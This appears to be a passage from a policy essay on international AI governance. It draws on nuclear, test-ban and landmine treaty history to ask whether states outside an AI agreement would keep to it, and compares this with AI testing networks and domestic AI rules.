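No AI agreement yet requires enough of its members to create a holdout like India, which never joined the NPT. If one did, its members could offer an outsider terms similar to India's. The outsider might let inspectors into named data centres in return for chips to use there, or report serious AI incidents in return for the results of members' model tests. It could also become an *associate*, which follows some of the rules and attends meetings but has no vote. India already has nearly this relationship with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it is an obvious candidate for associate status.

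Exchanging incident reports for test results looks the most promising, because even partial reporting brings some benefit. By contrast, in a pause on frontier development, an associate that stopped dangerous training in only three of its four large data centres would contribute almost nothing.

Inspecting named data centres would create the same problem as with uranium. A country with 50,000 chips of its own could import 100,000 more for inspected centres, move its civilian work there and use its own chips for a secret project. Inspectors would still find all the imported chips in the inspected centres.

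Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in data centres than in reactors. To make good weapons plutonium in a power reactor, operators have to replace the fuel much more often than usual, which inspectors can notice. A data centre can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a military model on the same chips in the afternoon, so part-time inspections like those at Tarapur would be easy to evade. Customers can also rent the chips from another country, so inspectors would need to know who was using a data centre as well as where it was.

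Model weights are even harder to control. If some plutonium leaves an inspected plant, less remains for the inspectors to count, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. A developer could train it in an inspected centre under agreed conditions, then copy it to an uninspected one and retrain it there.

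Inspections could still help to limit the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks. For this, the list of inspected sites would have to cover every data centre big enough for such a run, including military ones. An outsider that accepted this would be under something close to full-scope safeguards, which India has refused for more than fifty years.

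Offering associate status early could also reduce full membership of an AI agreement. The suppliers made their exception for India forty years after the NPT opened for signature, but an AI agreement would still be recruiting. Brazil, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates might become associates when they would otherwise have joined as full members, just as generous treatment of observers made waiting more attractive in the earlier example of whether to sign or wait. Founders could reserve chips and votes for full members, and state in advance which breaches would end an associate's benefits. They could also refuse to discuss special terms for the first few years, if they were willing to apply that rule to a country as large as India.

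## Whether states keep to agreements they have not joined

An AI agreement would lose little by accepting a state as an associate instead of a member if that state followed the rules as faithfully as members did. A few states have roughly followed treaties they had not joined, and if most outsiders would do the same, an agreement's founders could worry less about who signs. The longest test is France, which publicly promised to act like a member of the NPT and then stayed out for 24 years.

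### France's promise of 1968

France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968) records that the French ambassador, Armand Bérard, told the Assembly that France would not sign because it thought the real issue was nuclear disarmament. But he said France also did not want nuclear weapons to spread, and would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to" the treaty.

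Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, had suggested something similar in a note of February 1967. He wanted France to declare that it would never give other countries nuclear weapons or help them make any, though he did not advise signing the treaty. Perrin worried, among other things, that West Germany would build a bomb and end France's political dominance in the European Communities. So France had good reason to want other countries in the treaty, whether or not France joined.

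The promise was easier to keep than it sounds, because France had tested a bomb in 1960 and so could have kept its arsenal as a member. Membership would have obliged it not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and to require safeguards on the nuclear material and specialised equipment it sold them. Its exports are therefore the best test of whether it kept the promise.

Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in the late 1960s to 18% in the late 1970s. France also agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and to sell Iraq a large research reactor. *Oil for Atoms* (2022) traces French dealings in the Gulf to the recession that followed the 1973 oil price rise. Iran's shah offered France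 oil in exchange for nuclear technology, and Iraq exploited the rivalry to get its own reactor.

Most of these deals kept to the letter of the promise. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors would have had access to the Pakistani plant. When Henry Kissinger objected to the Pakistani sale in 1976, the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied that it fitted the principles suppliers had worked out in London the year before, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). French help for India is harder to defend. In 1969 France agreed to help India build a test breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which India has never opened to inspectors. An NPT member that supplied specialised equipment for it would have had to insist on inspections.

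But membership did not make West Germany more careful. It ratified the NPT in May 1975 and about a month later signed a deal to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which was outside the treaty. Sarkar finds that the United States restrained France more successfully than West Germany because it had more to offer the French. France did behave much like a member on exports, but mainly because the treaty let members sell almost anything under safeguards.

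Other suppliers did not think France's promise was enough. By 1972 a committee of NPT exporters had agreed on a list of goods that should trigger safeguards, but France took no part in the committee. One purpose of the Nuclear Suppliers Group was to bring France under common export rules without making it join the treaty, and France became the group's only participant outside the NPT.

French policy then also changed for domestic reasons. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted tighter controls on exports, while the atomic energy commission and the prime minister, Jacques Chirac, wanted sales. Chirac's Gaullist allies also saw sales as useful because more nuclear-armed countries would weaken the superpowers' dominance and give France more freedom to act. Chirac resigned in August 1976. Giscard set up a council to supervise nuclear exports, and in December France announced that it would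 authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants. *French nuclear decision* (The Press, 1976) reported that the Pakistani contract would apparently survive, but France backed out of it in 1978. The 1968 promise did not change, so it cannot explain why French export policy was looser in 1975 than in 1978.

In June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced that France would join the NPT. This left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1991). France joined on 3 August 1992. NonPro Archive's *France Signed the NPT* (1992) attributes France's long refusal to join to a principle of equity and a wish for an independent foreign policy. France probably stayed out to protect its status, since it could have kept its weapons as a member.

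### A test ban that works without being in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when all 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. This minimum participation clause is far stricter than the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires five ratifications. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

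Of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force, 35 have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (CTBTO, 2026). Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it. In total, 188 countries have signed and 179 have ratified, with Tonga the latest, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

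Nuclear testing has nearly stopped, even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996, and the treaty's organization, the CTBTO, counts only ten occasions since then on which a country has tested. Only North Korea has tested this century.

The treaty's monitoring network is also running, although the treaty has not entered into force. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By June 2025 the organisation had installed 301 stations, of which 292 were certified, according to CTBTO (2025). The network detected all of North Korea's declared tests, and every signatory gets the first results within hours. The organisation has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130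 million a year.

The ten nuclear tests since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 suggest that membership matters, because three states that never signed it carried out all of them. India and Pakistan each tested on two occasions in 1998, and North Korea tested on six between 2006 and 2017. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. As signatories, they should not defeat the treaty's purpose, an obligation that states outside the treaty have not accepted.

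The timing also makes it hard to give the treaty credit. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China finished their last tests in 1996, a few months before the treaty opened for signature. All five had stopped testing before they signed. The negotiations may have hurried France and China, but the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests by 1992 and needed further ones less than a newcomer would.

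The moratorium now looks less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes one of the allegations, that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available data from the monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, because distant instruments may not be able to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

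An on-site inspection might settle the question, but states can request one only after the treaty takes effect. The accusation therefore remains unresolved, and Trump has threatened to test "on an equal basis". In the meantime, the Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites. Campaigners suggested such measures in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

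The monitoring network depends on states' willingness to cooperate. Russia agreed to host about 30 of the network's facilities. In 2025, Norway and Panama's *High-level meeting to commemorate and promote the International Day against Nuclear Tests* urged Russia, which had revoked its ratification, to keep taking part and sharing data.

### American landmine policy

The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2020 it was the only NATO member outside it. But for years it did much of what the treaty requires. Congress had banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and American forces have hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. Amnesty International USA wrote in 2020 that the country had "functionally adhered" to several of the treaty's provisions, though not to those that would stop it from ordering the use of mines.

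| Date | American policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Obama administration limits their use to the Korean Peninsula |
| January 2020 | The Trump administration cancels the limit |
| June 2022 | The Biden administration restores it |
| November 2024 | The Biden administration approves a supply of mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | The second Trump administration cancels the limit again and orders a new policy |

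Every administration described its choice as a matter of American policy that it was free to make. In 2020, the White House said the limit on landmines could put American troops at a severe disadvantage (*Statement from the Press Secretary*). Two years later, after a review of several months (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*), officials said they would align policy outside Korea with "key provisions" of the treaty (Janes, 2022). The United States still transferred mines to Ukraine, which, as Common Dreams points out, belonged to the treaty and was not allowed to acquire them. The United States therefore helped a member break the main rules that it claimed to follow itself.

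The latest change came in a memo that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 2 December 2025. The memo rescinded the Department of War's existing landmine policy and gave officials 90 days to recommend a new one. Hegseth's aims included lifting the geographic limits, according to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. The public learned of the memo because the Post had obtained a copy.

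Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that same winter through a very different process. They announced their plans in the spring of 2025, their parliaments voted, and they then had to serve out their notice periods. The three Baltic states remained bound until 27 December, Finland until 10 January 2026 and Poland until 20 February. Their allies, anti-mine campaigners and Russia had most of a year to respond.

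These withdrawals also show how little a treaty can do once a member feels threatened. Still, Finland kept to the ban for 14 years under governments of different parties, while the United States has twice dropped its limit after the presidency changed parties.

### Whether treaties change what states do

States choose which treaties to join, so it is difficult to know how much of a member's compliance is due to the treaty. This is the *selection problem*. A state may sign a treaty because it already meant to do what the treaty requires, in which case it would have behaved the same way without joining.

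Suppose that 70 of 100 states like a rule and would follow it 95% of the time without a treaty. The other 30 dislike it and would follow it 40% of the time. If only the first 70 sign a treaty containing the rule, and no state changes its behaviour as a result, compliance is still 95% among members and 40% among outsiders. Someone comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that the treaty raised compliance by 55 percentage points.

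Suppose that 15 of the reluctant states also sign, and that membership raises their compliance from 40% to 70%. Average compliance among the 85 members is then about 91%, so the gap between members and outsiders shrinks to 51 points. The treaty now raises compliance, but comparing members with outsiders makes it look less effective than before.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. A country could belong to the Fund for decades before accepting this duty. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were much less likely to impose restrictions.

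Jana von Stein challenged this result in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The Fund encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they accepted the duty, so those that accepted had often already made the difficult changes. Von Stein used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a country accepts the duty and whether it later complies, which allows for hidden causes of both, such as a government's commitment to open trade. With that correction, accepting the duty had little effect of its own.

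Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection is a problem, but argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promises later. They objected that von Stein's results depended on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes are distributed. They instead compared countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, and found a large effect, close to the one Simmons had first reported.

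Neither method is fully convincing. Matching can make two countries alike only in things that researchers have measured, which do not include a government's private intentions. Von Stein's model is meant to account for those intentions, but it relies heavily on assumptions about them because nobody can observe them.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared NPT members with non-members. They used each country's record on other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make international commitments, and adjusted for this in the comparison. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A country's willingness to join treaties may be a poor guide to its secret nuclear intentions, so some of the difference probably still reflects which countries chose to join. But the result does suggest that the NPT kept some members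 from pursuing nuclear weapons.

The same caution applies to states outside a treaty. France's restraint and America's landmine policy were mostly choices that suited each government, though they may look like the influence of treaties neither country had joined. The United States changed its landmine policy when it no longer suited the country.

### What the AI testing network shares with outsiders

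The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum where governments work together on testing AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They renamed it in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

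Members have run at least three joint tests. In the first, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes weekly meetings at which experts coordinated the work. Each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that members could see how those choices affected the scores.

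Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, which examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists six other participants, including Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States. Members evidently do not always take part in joint work, and states can benefit from it without being members. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It looked at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

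Much of what the network produces is free to anyone. Its first guide to good practice, from July 2026, is for independent evaluators, and NAAIMES (2026) expects governments "in the Network and outside of it" to need such methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from AISI, the British testing institute, describes the guide's contents, which include how to choose a test that suits the question, make two evaluations comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. Officials in countries outside the network, such as India and Brazil, can download the guide. The two software platforms from the first joint test are also free.

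Outsiders don't attend the meetings, so they have no say in what members test next. They may also not see the most sensitive results. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but should withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. Members don't necessarily share these details with one another either, but ten institutes that have worked together for two years are more likely to do so than institutes that have not.

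Progress in safety research depends on the best single effort, so a state that wants the results but has little to contribute has only a weak reason to join an agreement.

### Domestic rules and declarations

States can also follow an agreement's aims by passing their own laws. Schwab and colleagues studied how far twenty middle-power jurisdictions have done this. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for rules on general-purpose AI, and recorded when a thorough search found nothing. They examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

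Only the European Union has binding rules in all four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. Ninety allow developers or users to assess themselves, and thirty allow for an independent evaluator. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

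The table compares these rules with two non-binding declarations, the Call for Control at its launch in September 2026 and the Paris Call as it stood on 10 November.

| State | Declarations endorsed | Domestic rules by 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Neither | Binding duties on AI businesses to assess and manage risks |
| Brazil | Neither | Binding rules for courts and election material, with a wider bill not yet passed |
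| India | Neither | Some rules or guidance in all four areas, with voluntary evaluation |
| Japan | Paris Call | Guidance in all four areas, but no binding law |
| United Kingdom | Paris Call | Some coverage in all four areas, and a testing institute without legal powers |
| Canada | Both | Nothing on reporting serious incidents |
| United Arab Emirates | Call for Control | Nothing on reporting serious incidents |
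| Kenya | Call for Control | Coverage in all four areas, but no binding law |
| South Africa | Call for Control | Nothing in any of the four areas |

For these nine states, international declarations are a poor guide to domestic law. South Korea endorsed neither text but has some of the strictest AI rules. South Africa's president called for mandatory testing of frontier models when his own country had no rules on them. The European signatories' declarations match their domestic law more closely, because the EU's AI Act binds companies in Germany, the Netherlands and Finland.

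The researchers stopped collecting rules before either declaration existed, so the comparison is better evidence of which states sign than of how signing affects them. If South Africa and Canada adopt incident-reporting rules in the next two years and similar non-signatories do not, that would be some evidence that the declarations had an effect.

Written rules also do not fully predict behaviour. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's voluntary rules may change behaviour more than some binding rules do elsewhere. An absolute prohibition, in turn, can have less effect than its wording suggests if breaches go undetected, and 27 of the 39 in the sample include no way to detect one.

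### What good conduct from outside cannot supply

A state that keeps to an agreement without joining it gives other states no right to check its conduct. The test-ban monitoring network can record a tremor at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, but nobody can demand to visit the site. Even the limited inspections in India, Israel and Pakistan rest on formal agreements with the IAEA. A state outside an agreement also has no duty to warn others before it changes its policy, which may last only as long as the government that chose it. When Poland withdrew from the mine-ban treaty, its neighbours knew months ahead when it would be free to lay mines. The United States has never joined that treaty, and its landmine policy changed as soon as a new one was signed.

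Whether a state joins a binding limit on frontier AI or only observes it voluntarily might matter a great deal. A state that had not joined could start a forbidden training run on the day its government changed its mind. Members would have no inspectors in its data centres and no notice period in which to prepare.

Today's non-binding AI texts place no more legal obligation on the states that sign them than on those that stay out. Japan endorsed the Paris Call and South Korea did not, but Japan's endorsement gives no other government the right to inspect a data centre in Tokyo. Japan could withdraw its support without notice, and its next prime minister could ignore the text without breaking any law. The Council of Europe convention will be binding once it takes effect, but Schwab and colleagues found that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duty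 specific to general-purpose models.

This reply is largely right. States that participate informally currently get most of the benefits of joining an AI agreement, because joining brings so few. Signing still gives domestic critics a promise to quote, and it may give a government a better claim to help write the next text. But these advantages are small, and a government can get some of them without signing if it publishes its test results and attends meetings.

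A state can make its restraint last longer by writing it into domestic law. South Korea's rules will outlast the government that introduced them unless the legislature changes them, and a legislative debate would give other countries some warning. Legislatures do change such rules, as the EU has done by repeatedly delaying parts of its AI Act. A foreign government that suspected a breach would still need South Korea's permission to inspect.
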